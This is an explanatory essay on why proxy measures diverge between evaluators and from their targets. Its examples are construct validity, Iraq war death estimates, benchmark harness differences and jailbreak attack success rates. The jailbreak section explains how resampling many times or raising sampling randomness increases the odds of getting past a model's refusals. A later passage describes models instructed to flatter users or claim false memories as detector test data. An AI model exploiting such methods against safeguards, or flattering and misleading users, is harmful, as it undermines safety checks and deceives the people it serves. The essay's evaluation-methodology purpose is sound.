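# How proxy measures diverge between evaluators and from what they stand for

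## What a proxy measure is, and the two gaps it can open

A proxy measure is a number that people use in place of a quantity they cannot observe directly, often because nothing better is available. Sociologists use income to stand for a person's social and economic position. Many US school districts use changes in pupils' test scores to stand for how well a teacher teaches. AI developers report the share of test questions a model answers correctly, and readers take the figure as a sign of how well the model reasons or writes code.

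Proxy measures can go wrong in two ways. Competent people measuring the same thing can get different values, and those values, whether or not they agree, can be far from the quantity they stand for. Readers can spot a disagreement by comparing two reports, but the distance from the real quantity is much harder to see because nobody has its true value.

### Why some quantities need a proxy

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brings measurement theory from the social sciences into computer science, begins with height, a quantity that seems to need no proxy. Even with a ruler, somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. Once those decisions are made, the remaining errors are small and come from a tilted ruler, coarse marks or a misreading. If these errors don't lean in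 either direction, the average of many readings approaches the true height.

Crime is hard to measure for a different reason: a true number of crimes exists, but no one knows it. COMPAS, a program American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests include some innocent people and miss every crime that led to no arrest.

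There is no record of true values, even in principle, against which to check a measure of social position, a teacher's effectiveness or intelligence. An observer who saw everything could count crimes, but would have to decide what intelligence is before measuring it. Psychologists call such quantities constructs. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the founding paper on the subject, defines a construct as an attribute that a researcher postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance.

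Much of what people want to know about AI models is like intelligence in this respect. Kearns (2025) remarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it scores on any particular test, because they want it to file their taxes or teach their children.

### The parts of a measurement

GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 tests for language models, uses it to show how such a test is constructed. The *target*, the real quantity or property that the measure should stand for, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. GSM8K is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The *operationalisation* is the step from a defined concept to a concrete procedure that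 yields numbers, in this case from "multi-step mathematical reasoning" to "these word problems, marked in this way".

The *scorer* is whatever decides whether an answer counts as a success. For GSM8K, a program checks whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. For other tests, a person or another language model decides. Scorers can reject good answers. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe a model that failed a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

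An *evaluator* is a person or organisation that runs the test to produce a value of the measure, such as a company that tests its own model before release or a university group that repeats the test afterwards. The evaluator uses software called a *harness* to give each problem to the model, supply a calculator or other tools if the evaluator allows them, and collect the answers. Two evaluators may well use different harnesses for the same benchmark and model.

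The remaining term, *estimand*, comes from statistics and means the exactly defined quantity that a procedure estimates. One set of answers can be used to estimate more than one such quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how a model does on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (how it would do across a wider population of similar questions). If an evaluator reports "80%" without specifying which of the two it estimates, the reader has to guess. Both also differ from the target, mathematical reasoning.

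### From a loose concept to a number

In *Measurement Validity* (2001), the political scientists Adcock and Collier divide the process of getting from a concept to a measurement into four levels. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to AI systems and illustrates the levels by measuring the amount of text in a language model's output that demeans social groups.

The top level is the *background concept*, which covers everything that anyone might mean by demeaning text, about any group. The researchers narrow this to a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition that ties the idea to things one can observe. They choose some groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and some linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal or to a disease. They then define the quantity as the total number of times these patterns occur. The work so far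 is all theoretical. Next they build *instruments*, the procedures for counting the patterns. They must decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers will mark the texts, and whoever does it needs written guidelines, training and a trial run. Finally, the researchers apply the instruments to a sample of outputs to get *measurements*.

Each step down can introduce a different kind of fault. A colleague may notice that the chosen patterns leave out common slurs, or disabled readers may object that the definition misses the habit of calling them "inspirational". Both are faults in the definition, and even very careful annotators could not fix them. A software bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the instrument, even if the definition is sound. When the definition and the instrument both work as intended, the sample of outputs may still not resemble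 the outputs users get.

Adcock and Collier wanted, among other things, to keep arguments about concepts separate from arguments about measurement. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often make this impossible by going straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype broadly and leave crowdworkers to decide questions such as whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Each worker applies their own definition, and readers can't separate those definitions in the final score.

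### Reliability and construct validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements under the same conditions agree. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics, and validity to lack of bias.

Tim Clifford, a New York City middle-school teacher with over 26 years' experience, once scored 6 out of 100 on a model that rates teachers by their pupils' test results. The next year he scored 96. Jacobs and Wallach take the case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* and treat it as a failure of reliability, since teachers hardly change that much in a year. (Strictly speaking the conditions were probably not the same, because a new year tends to bring new pupils. But a rating of the teacher that swings by 90 points with the class is in trouble either way.)

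Repeating a measurement exposes an inconsistent measure but not one that is consistently wrong. American health systems use models to pick patients for programmes that give extra help with complex conditions, and many of these models use predicted cost as a proxy for need. Costs are easy to record, and a recount would give much the same total. But a patient's costs depend on access to care as well as on health. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach discuss, examined one such model and found that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

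Forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two ways for a measure to go wrong like this. The test may leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or it may pick up something outside the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. A history test written in difficult prose is partly a reading test, so poor readers who know their history lose marks on it. A reading passage that some pupils already know well inflates their scores. Messick describes this surplus variance as *reliable*, meaning that it recurs, so the poor reader will do badly again next week.

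Messick treats validity as a property of the meaning people give to a score, not of the test itself. For example, Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when somebody tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to justify claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead.

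Researchers can't observe proneness to anxiety directly, but they can collect other results that the two readings predict differently. In the imagined case, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. If the test measured ambition, it should have correlated with social class and vocational aim, so that reading becomes hard to defend. The case for the anxiety reading rests on all these results together, because no single one settles the question.

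Evidence of this sort can even lead people to trust a proxy over the standard they first checked it against. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust mercury columns because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Thermometers then replaced touch as the standard because observers agreed well when reading them, melting points varied little on them, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluation mostly lacks a comparable theory that explicitly states what it is to be capable of something.

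Jacobs and Wallach sort the evidence for validity into seven kinds. The table pairs each with a check that Wallach and colleagues suggest for the measure of demeaning text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models used as scorers.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Check for demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | Ask a colleague, who may notice the missing slurs |
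| Content | Does it cover the concept, and only the concept? | Consult members of the groups; audit the instruments |
| Convergent | Does it match sound measures of the same concept? | Compare it with a classifier for the same patterns |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | Compare it with a measure of text that is merely hostile |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the measure? | Try to predict whether the user's input mentioned the groups |
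| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people already know? | See whether demeaning outputs draw user complaints |
| Consequential | What follows from its use? | Look for suppression of text that group members ask for about their own lives |

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

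Convergent evidence is the most tempting kind because it requires only a second measure, but it is easy to misread. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, that result alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other or the idea of the construct. A correlation can mislead too. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with the scores of other programs that also count arrests as crimes, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that this would give a false sense of security.

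### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

A little algebra makes the warning exact. Let $T$ be the target and $E$ the evaluator's estimand. Let $M$ be the average that the evaluator's procedure would give over endless repetitions, and $X$ the number the evaluator reports. Then

$$X = T + (E - T) + (M - E) + (X - M).$$

The three brackets are the *definition gap* $D$, the *systematic error* $S$ and the *noise* $N$, so that

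$$X = T + D + S + N.$$

The definition gap opens when someone turns the loose concept into an exact quantity. Systematic error arises when the instruments miss that quantity even on average. Noise is the chance variation in a particular run. The equation must hold because $E$ and $M$ cancel, provided that the target exists and all four quantities share a scale.

Jo and Wilson start from the classical version of this, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages to zero. They say nearly all current AI evaluations make this assumption when they report a plain average. Their more realistic version adds separate systematic terms for question phrasing, settings such as the randomness of the model's sampling, and context such as standing instructions to the model. These terms all belong to $S$. The equation has no term for the definition gap.

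Now take two evaluators, A and B, with the same target. Subtract one report from the other:

$$X_A - X_B = (D_A - D_B) + (S_A - S_B) + (N_A - N_B).$$

The target has dropped out. So has every error that the two have in common.

Suppose a model could complete 50% of the real tasks in some line of office work. Evaluators A and B both test it on tidied-up tasks, which adds 10 points to its score. Lenient scoring adds another 5 points for A and 4 for B. Luck raises A's result slightly and lowers B's slightly.

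| | Target | Definition gap | Systematic error | Noise | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 50 | +10 | +5 | +1 | 66 |
| Evaluator B | 50 | +10 | +4 | −1 | 63 |
| A minus B | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 | 3 |

The evaluators' scores differ by 3 points, but they are 16 and 13 points too high. A reader who sees 66 and 63 would probably conclude that the true value is in the low or middle sixties. If the tidied-up tasks had added 30 points instead of 10, the scores would have been 86 and 83, still 3 apart. More runs would not help, because A's average would settle at 65, which is very reliable but 15 points too high. More evaluators of the same kind would not help either, because averaging their scores would not remove the 10 points added to all of them.

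Disagreement is a little more informative. If two reports on one target differ by 3, their errors also differ by 3, so at least one error must be 1.5 or more in size. The reports don't set an upper limit on either error or show which evaluator is closer.

The same cancellation can help when one evaluator compares two models. If A's procedure adds 15 points to every model's score, the scores are all too high, but the differences between models are right, apart from noise. People who say a flawed benchmark is still good enough for ranking rely on this, but it holds only if the error is the same for every model ranked. Suppose a second model can do 40% of the real tasks but met some of the test questions in training, so its systematic error is +15 where the first model's was +5. Ignoring noise, A gets 50 + 10 + 5 = 65 for the first model and 40 + 10 + 15 = 65 for the second, which hides the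 first model's real lead of 10 points. Uneven errors are fairly common outside AI. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men overstated their height more often than women, and by more. The care-cost models also failed in this way, because the gap between cost and need differed between Black and white patients.

All of this assumes that A and B have the same target. If they mean different things by "office work" or "reasoning", their targets differ, and the difference between their reports includes an extra term, $T_A - T_B$, that is not an error by either of them. Better instruments and longer runs don't change that term, and readers who have only the two reports can't distinguish it from a difference in definition gaps.

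## When evaluators measure different quantities under one name

Suppose evaluators A and B had unlimited data and perfect instruments. Noise and systematic error would vanish from both reports, and each evaluator would report exactly the quantity they had defined. In the notation above, $S$ and $N$ would be zero for both, so that

$$X_A - X_B = E_A - E_B.$$

If two evaluators' numbers would still differ with unlimited data and perfect instruments, the evaluators must have defined different quantities. This is called *definition divergence*.

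If both evaluators have published their definitions, anyone can reason through what number each definition would give if the record of the facts were complete. Nobody can run this test in practice, but thinking it through shows which disagreements more data could settle.

### Contested concepts

Some concepts have several reasonable definitions, and no authority decides between them. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described such concepts in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), with democracy as one example. Some people use the word mainly to mean that citizens can choose and remove their governments. Others mean that any citizen can reach high office, or that citizens take an active part in political life. Calling a country democratic also praises it, so people have a reason to argue over the word. Gallie thought that each side could defend its usage with good arguments, but that no argument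 would end the dispute.

A country might vote out its government at most elections even though only a third of its citizens vote. A democracy index based on how often voters remove governments would rank it high, and one based on participation would rank it low. Both indexes could use perfect data, and both would correctly measure what their makers chose to measure. A reader would be mistaken to treat both as "the level of democracy" and ask which one is right.

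Many differences in definition are much less fundamental than this. Two evaluators may have picked different periods or populations for convenience, and would be willing to use the same ones if someone pointed out the mismatch.

### Deaths in the Iraq war

By January 2008, published figures for Iraqi deaths between the invasion of March 2003 and the middle of 2006 ran from 47,668 to almost 655,000. The lowest figure counted violent deaths of civilians and came from Iraq Body Count, a project that collects and checks press reports of killings.

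The highest estimate came from *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq*, a household survey published in *The Lancet*. Burnham, Lafta and colleagues (2006) sent teams of doctors to 47 clusters of neighbouring households to ask who had died since January 2002. The death rate rose from 5.5 per 1,000 people a year before the invasion to 13.3 after it. From this rise, the researchers estimated 654,965 *excess deaths* (deaths beyond those expected at the pre-war rate) and attributed 601,027 of them to violence.

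Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization carried out a larger survey, the Iraq Family Health Survey. *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group, 2008) used its interviews to estimate 151,000 violent deaths.

| | Iraq Body Count | Iraq Family Health Survey | *Lancet* survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline quantity | Documented violent deaths of civilians | Violent deaths, combatants included | Excess deaths from all causes |
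| Basis | Press reports | 9,345 households | 1,849 households |
| Headline figure | 47,668 | 151,000 | 654,965 |
| Violent deaths | 47,668 | 151,000 | 601,027 |
| 95% range for violent deaths | None | 104,000–223,000 | 426,369–793,663 |

Excess deaths and violent deaths are different quantities. If a wartime power cut stops a hospital's machines and a patient dies, that is an excess death but not a violent one. Excess deaths also depend on a guess about how many people would have died without the war. The economist Spagat points out in *Estimating the Human Costs of War* that a drought may both start a war and kill people, in which case the usual calculation attributes the drought's deaths to the war.

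Differences in definition explain at most about a quarter of the spread between the headline figures, the highest and lowest of which are about 607,000 apart. Counting only violent deaths lowers the highest figure from 654,965 to 601,027, which removes about 54,000, or 9%, of that gap. Iraq Body Count's figure still leaves out combatants, whom both surveys include, and deaths that no one reported. If we exclude it, the two remaining surveys measure the same quantity over almost exactly the same period, but their figures are still 450,000 apart, and the *Lancet* figure is four times the other.

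Both surveys estimated the same quantity, the number of violent deaths in Iraq, so different definitions don't explain the fourfold gap. At least one estimate must be wrong by 225,000 or more. Sampling chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, since the top of one published range (223,000) is far below the bottom of the other (426,369).

Iraq Body Count's figure is harder to classify. It could be exactly right as a count of documented civilian deaths and still be a third of 151,000, but it is a serious undercount if a newspaper prints it as the death toll of the war. Iraq Body Count's *PLOS study compared to IBC and others* (2015) gives the project's count for 2003 to 2011 as about 119,000 civilian deaths, or 162,000 with combatants included. If that proportion also applied up to mid-2006, adding combatants would raise 47,668 to about 65,000, and the Family Health Survey's figure would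 be a little over twice as high instead of three times.

#### Why the two surveys disagree

Les Roberts, who co-wrote the *Lancet* study, replied that it had far more in common with the new survey than first appeared. In a statement excerpted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Lancet Study Author Assesses New Report on Iraqi Death Toll*, he pointed out that overall mortality had doubled in one survey and risen 2.4-fold in the other.

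He was right that the gap depends on the quantity measured. In the Family Health Survey, deaths from non-violent causes also rose, from 3.07 to 4.92 per 1,000 people a year. For the population and period covered by the 151,000 estimate, that comes to about 167,000 extra deaths. The survey's estimate of violent deaths was about 98,000 before the researchers corrected for unreported ones. Adding the two gives roughly 265,000 excess deaths, and the *Lancet* total is about 2.5 times that. But some of the rise in non-violent deaths may not be real. The Study Group suspected that families were less likely to report deaths from further back, which would make the pre-war rate too low. The survey's pre-war rate for adult men was 2.0 per 1,000, against a WHO estimate of 4.2 for Syria and Jordan.

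The two surveys also disagree about when and where people died by violence. For the first 14 months after the invasion, the Family Health Survey estimated 128 violent deaths a day and the *Lancet* survey 231. For the year to June 2006, the figures are 126 and 925. Baghdad accounts for 54% of violent deaths in the Family Health Survey and 26% in the *Lancet* survey. The Study Group calculated that if 925 a day were right, its own interviewers would have missed as many as 87% of that year's violent deaths, which it thought highly improbable.

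Critics of the *Lancet* survey focus on its small sample and on how the teams chose houses. Violence in Iraq was concentrated in certain places, so a few unusually bad clusters out of 47 could dominate the total. Spagat, a persistent critic of the survey, reports simulations in which surveys of this kind easily overestimate violent deaths by a factor of three or more. He and several co-authors have also argued that the rule for choosing streets favoured violent areas, which could produce a threefold error by itself. He has also published what he regards as evidence of fabricated data. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured the survey's lead researcher for refusing to disclose essential facts about his methods, but the censure doesn't show that the number was wrong.

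The original paper gives evidence against some of these criticisms. The teams asked for a death certificate in 545 cases and saw one in 501. The pre-war death rate agreed with other sources, and the new data gave 112,000 excess deaths for the period covered by the same team's earlier survey, which had found about 98,000. Burnham and colleagues admitted that interviewers might have drifted, perhaps unconsciously, towards badly affected houses, but said there was no evidence that they had. The certificates offer some protection against families inventing deaths, but none against a sample from the wrong streets.

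The Family Health Survey also has weaknesses. Insecurity kept its teams out of 115 of the 1,086 clusters. The researchers filled the gap for Baghdad and Anbar with ratios from Iraq Body Count, which meant assuming that the unvisited clusters in Baghdad had four times the death rate of the visited ones. They then assumed that families had failed to report 35% of deaths, because households often break up after a death, and raised the total to match. Spagat objects that the Baghdad step adds 30,000 deaths on a very strong assumption. He thinks the correction for unreported deaths, which adds roughly another 50,000, has little basis in data. If a household splits in two after a death, he says, both halves might report it. Without that correction the estimate falls to 98,000. The *Lancet* team made no such correction, so the like-for-like gap between the surveys is sixfold.

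Burnham and colleagues could find only one war, Bosnia's, in which passive recording such as press counts had captured more than 20% of the deaths that population surveys found. In Guatemala, newspapers reported over half of political killings in quiet years and under 5% in the worst ones. In reply, Iraq Body Count cites a later survey that Burnham co-wrote, *Mortality in Iraq associated with the 2003-2011 war and occupation* (2013). From its own reanalysis of that survey's data, the project estimates about 130,000 violent deaths up to mid-2006, with a range of 20,000 to 280,000. That estimate is close to the Family Health Survey's and less than a quarter of the *Lancet* figure.

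The evidence favours the Family Health Survey's figure, or something near it, over the *Lancet* survey's. But its supporting sources are less independent than they look. Iraq Body Count is a party to the dispute and did the reworking itself. The Family Health Survey used Iraq Body Count's ratios for Baghdad, so the two were bound to agree fairly well about Baghdad's share of the deaths.

### Attack success rates

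AI developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and testers try to get past the refusals, a practice called jailbreaking. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a scorer marks as successful. People use it to claim that one model is safer, or one attack method more effective, than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when such comparisons are meaningful.

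Suppose that in a medical trial, 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% on a new one are reported alive after three years. If the 65% turned out to be the survival rate after two years, people would reject the comparison, however many patients had taken part.

For jailbreaking, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability has no definite value until someone specifies a *threat model*, which has three parts:

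- an exact criterion for a harmful reply, as an ideal expert would apply it
- a distribution of harmful requests, which sets what attackers ask for and how often
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and what resources they have.

The evaluator must also decide how to combine the results of several tries at the same request.

Two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing their estimands makes sense for the claim in question. *Measurement validity* means that each reported rate is a sound measurement of its own estimand. To examine conceptual coherence alone, Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect scorer and a perfectly drawn set of requests, then look at what differences remain. This approach is very close to the unlimited-data test.

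A definition can be exact and still be bad. One example is defining a harmful reply as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". An evaluator could measure that perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

#### One try or fifty

Suppose a model complies with a particular harmful request with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it refuses $K$ times in a row is $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

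$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If $p$ is 2%, the success rate is 2% for one try, 18% for ten tries and $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, for fifty. One evaluator could report 2% and another 64% for the same model and request, and both could be right. The 2% figure is the better guide to what happens when someone asks once, and the 64% figure to what happens when someone keeps asking.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that used "success rate" for two different quantities. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one on the same model. They drew 392 replies to each request with their own method and had a scoring model pick the most promising, but drew only one reply with the established method. Even a request with a 1% chance per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The new method may be better,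 but we can't tell from these two rates. A fairer comparison would also give the established method 392 tries, which was possible because it already produced 500 candidate prompts for each request.

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some text-generation settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues took two sizes of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, and generated 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The one-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

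The many-try success rate can rise while the one-try rate stays the same, because the many-try rate depends on how successes are spread across requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% with either one try or 49. If each request succeeds 20% of the time, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the 49-try rate is more than 99.9%. More randomness moved Llama 2 part of the way from the first pattern towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance.

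The same caution applies to the 2% and the 64%. If 2% is an average over many requests, the share of requests that succeed at least once in fifty tries could be anywhere from 2%, if one request in fifty always succeeds and the rest never do, to 64%, if all requests are equally likely to succeed.

The usual baseline of a single try is also too weak when attacks get repeated tries. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods, allowing roughly 50 tries per request, and compared them with asking the plain request once. For the smaller Llama 2 model, asking once succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same plain requests to that model 50 times each with highly random sampling, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of them. In Chu and colleagues' test, the best of the 17 methods scored 88% and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two teams used different scorers,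 so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable.

Chu and colleagues and another team both report a "Top-1" rate, but they calculate it differently. Chu and colleagues count a request as a success if any version of the attack works on it. The other team reports the success rate of the single version that works best across all requests. If one version works only on half the requests and another only on the other half, the first rate is 100% and the second is 50%.

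#### When the requests don't match the claim

Rates can be meant to estimate the same quantity and still be invalid measurements. The scorer may make more errors on one model than on another, or the requests may not fit their label. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, including one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and judged that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Several requests ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, rather than asking it to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a sign that models were breaking the policy.

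Comparing compliance rates across categories of harm has a similar problem, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. The requests for adult content could be a much easier test than the requests for hate speech. The comparison would make sense if the requests in each category came from real use, because the rates would then show how often the model complies with each kind in practice.

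Evaluators can measure the same quantity with different procedures. To compare toxic speech in English and French on a Canadian service, an evaluator needs one definition but a separate set of instruments for each language. Testers who only want to show that a failure is possible can mostly ignore these differences, because one example is enough.

### Two correct labels on one reply

Two evaluators can even disagree about a single reply and both be right. To test whether a detector can spot flattery, for example, researchers often instruct a model to flatter and then see whether the detector flags its replies. Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, observes that this mixes two questions. *Exposure* is whether the model wrote the reply under the instruction. *Manifestation* is whether the behaviour actually appears in the reply. (A single score for how faithfully a model's written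 reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer can hide similar differences in what the evaluator asked.)

Shin collected 720 replies from three models. For half of the replies, the models were instructed to flatter users, make them dependent or claim false memories. For the other half, they were given matched neutral instructions. The instructed behaviour appeared in 61.4% of the first group. The other 140 or so replies in that group are correctly labelled positive for exposure to the instruction and negative for manifestation of the behaviour.

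He then scored two detectors against each set of labels. One was a small model he had trained for this sort of auditing, and the other was a leading general-purpose model used as a judge. The scores below are the chance that a detector ranks a random positive reply above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Exposure | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.804 | 0.690 |
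| Judge, yes-or-no verdict | 0.718 | 0.811 |
| Judge, confidence score | 0.834 | 0.958 |

When the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, the small model did better than the judge on exposure and worse on manifestation. With a confidence score and a separate question for each target, the judge was far ahead on manifestation, and the difference on exposure was within the range of chance. The answer format therefore affected which detector did better, but in every format Shin tried, switching labels moved the gap between the two detectors by roughly 0.2.

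These scores are provisional. A single AI judge assigned the manifestation labels, so the other judge's lead on manifestation may partly reflect the similarity between the two models. The small model also had an advantage on exposure because its training was closer to that question. Neither point affects the distinction between exposure and manifestation. A perfect detector of exposure would flag all 360 instructed replies, and an evaluator using the manifestation labels would count about 140 of those as false alarms.

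## When the test conditions differ

Two evaluators can agree on a definition, use the same questions and still report different scores for the same model because they ran it under different conditions. One may word the prompt differently, allow longer answers, give the model different tools or access it through another company's servers. If the definition fixes the conditions, any departure from them is a systematic error, the $S$ in the earlier equation. If the definition leaves them open, both evaluators may have measured correctly.

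### Three ways to read one answer

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a test made up of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. Hugging Face's post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the software used to run the test. Three programs gave a model the same questions, but each used a different method to determine its answer.

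A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of following the text so far. The program running the test has to turn those probabilities into a choice of A, B, C or D.

- The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares the probabilities of the four letters and ignores everything else. A model whose likeliest next word is "Zygote" still gets the mark if it ranks the right letter above the other three.
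- HELM, a program from Stanford, takes the text that the model would actually produce. "Zygote" is then a wrong answer, however the model ranks the letters.
- The EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and wording together.

For an answer made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the third method adds up logarithms:

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

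Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long or oddly phrased options tend to score lower even when they are right. A program can divide the sum of log probabilities by $n$ to reduce the effect of length.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. These are six of them, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
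| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came third with the first two programs and first with EleutherAI's. The errors differed from model to model, so they did not cancel when people compared models. Switching from the original program to EleutherAI's lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points and Falcon 40B's by only 3, and raised Falcon 7B's by nearly 10. Falcon 7B trailed LLaMA 13B by 22 points with the original program, where it did no better than guessing, but by less than 3 with EleutherAI's.

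The Berkeley and Stanford programs agree to within 2.5 points even though they read the answer differently. Every prompt began with five solved examples, which made the model much more likely to reply with a letter, so replies like "Zygote" were probably rare. EleutherAI's program also worded the prompt slightly differently, leaving out the line naming the subject and putting "Choices:" before the options. Hugging Face did not test the wording and the reading method separately, so the table doesn't show how much each affected the scores.

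Volunteers soon rewrote EleutherAI's program to match the original, but Hugging Face did not call the original method correct. Comparing only the four letters may help weak models too much, because it rules out every other reply. It also requires probabilities that companies selling access to closed models don't always reveal.

### Bugs and effort in a joint government test

Government testers had a similar problem a year later. The American, British and Singaporean members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to find out how well they could work together. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, but their results still differed by more than 5 points.

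The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and allowed different numbers of tokens for the reasoning. A model that runs out of tokens just before answering gets no credit for its reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the British team and 96.4% for the American one.

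Scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, differed because the teams put different amounts of effort into getting a good performance out of the model, not because of bugs. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, tuned the instructions to this particular test and got 82.7. The Network thought the right amount of effort depends on what the test is for.

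### Settings, servers and simple tests

*Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, goes through the benchmarking process step by step. Its main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Four popular software libraries each word the instructions differently, and their default temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses words, ranges from 0 to 1.

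Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. A real effect of 2 or 3 points could still easily go unnoticed, because a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

The servers made more difference. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model and sell access to it, and evaluators often rent such access. Epoch put GPQA Diamond to five open models through various companies, changing nothing but the company, and averaged four runs each time. The scores varied with the company for every model. Many of the causes were mundane:

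- some companies refused requests that came too fast
- some returned empty replies, or cut replies off below the length they advertised
- Amazon's service never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so low, medium and high effort all scored the same.

If a question still returned an error after three tries, Epoch marked the answer wrong, which it does not do for the results it publishes. The experiment therefore shows how far off a careless evaluator's results could be, and probably exaggerates the differences a careful one would see. But careful testing takes time, and evaluators are under the most pressure to publish quickly when a model is new, which is also when the servers are least reliable. The faults were worse for GLM-4.6, then a new model, than for the more established Qwen3.

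Even so, published GPQA scores agree well. In a separate check, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's score with its own. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch got 84.5%. The largest gap was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 69.8% against 67.0%. For each model Epoch computed

$$z = \frac{\text{developer's score} - \text{Epoch's score}}{\text{Epoch's standard error}}$$

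and no value went beyond 1 in either direction, where about 2 would have suggested a real difference. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

Because the standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, the check could have missed inflation of 4 points, and in some cases 6. Developers reported seven of the eight scores themselves, and the other came from an outside evaluator. Six of the developers' seven scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher, but chance could produce that pattern. The check also covers only one model per company and one benchmark, GPQA. It is good evidence against large inflation on GPQA but provides little evidence about other tests.

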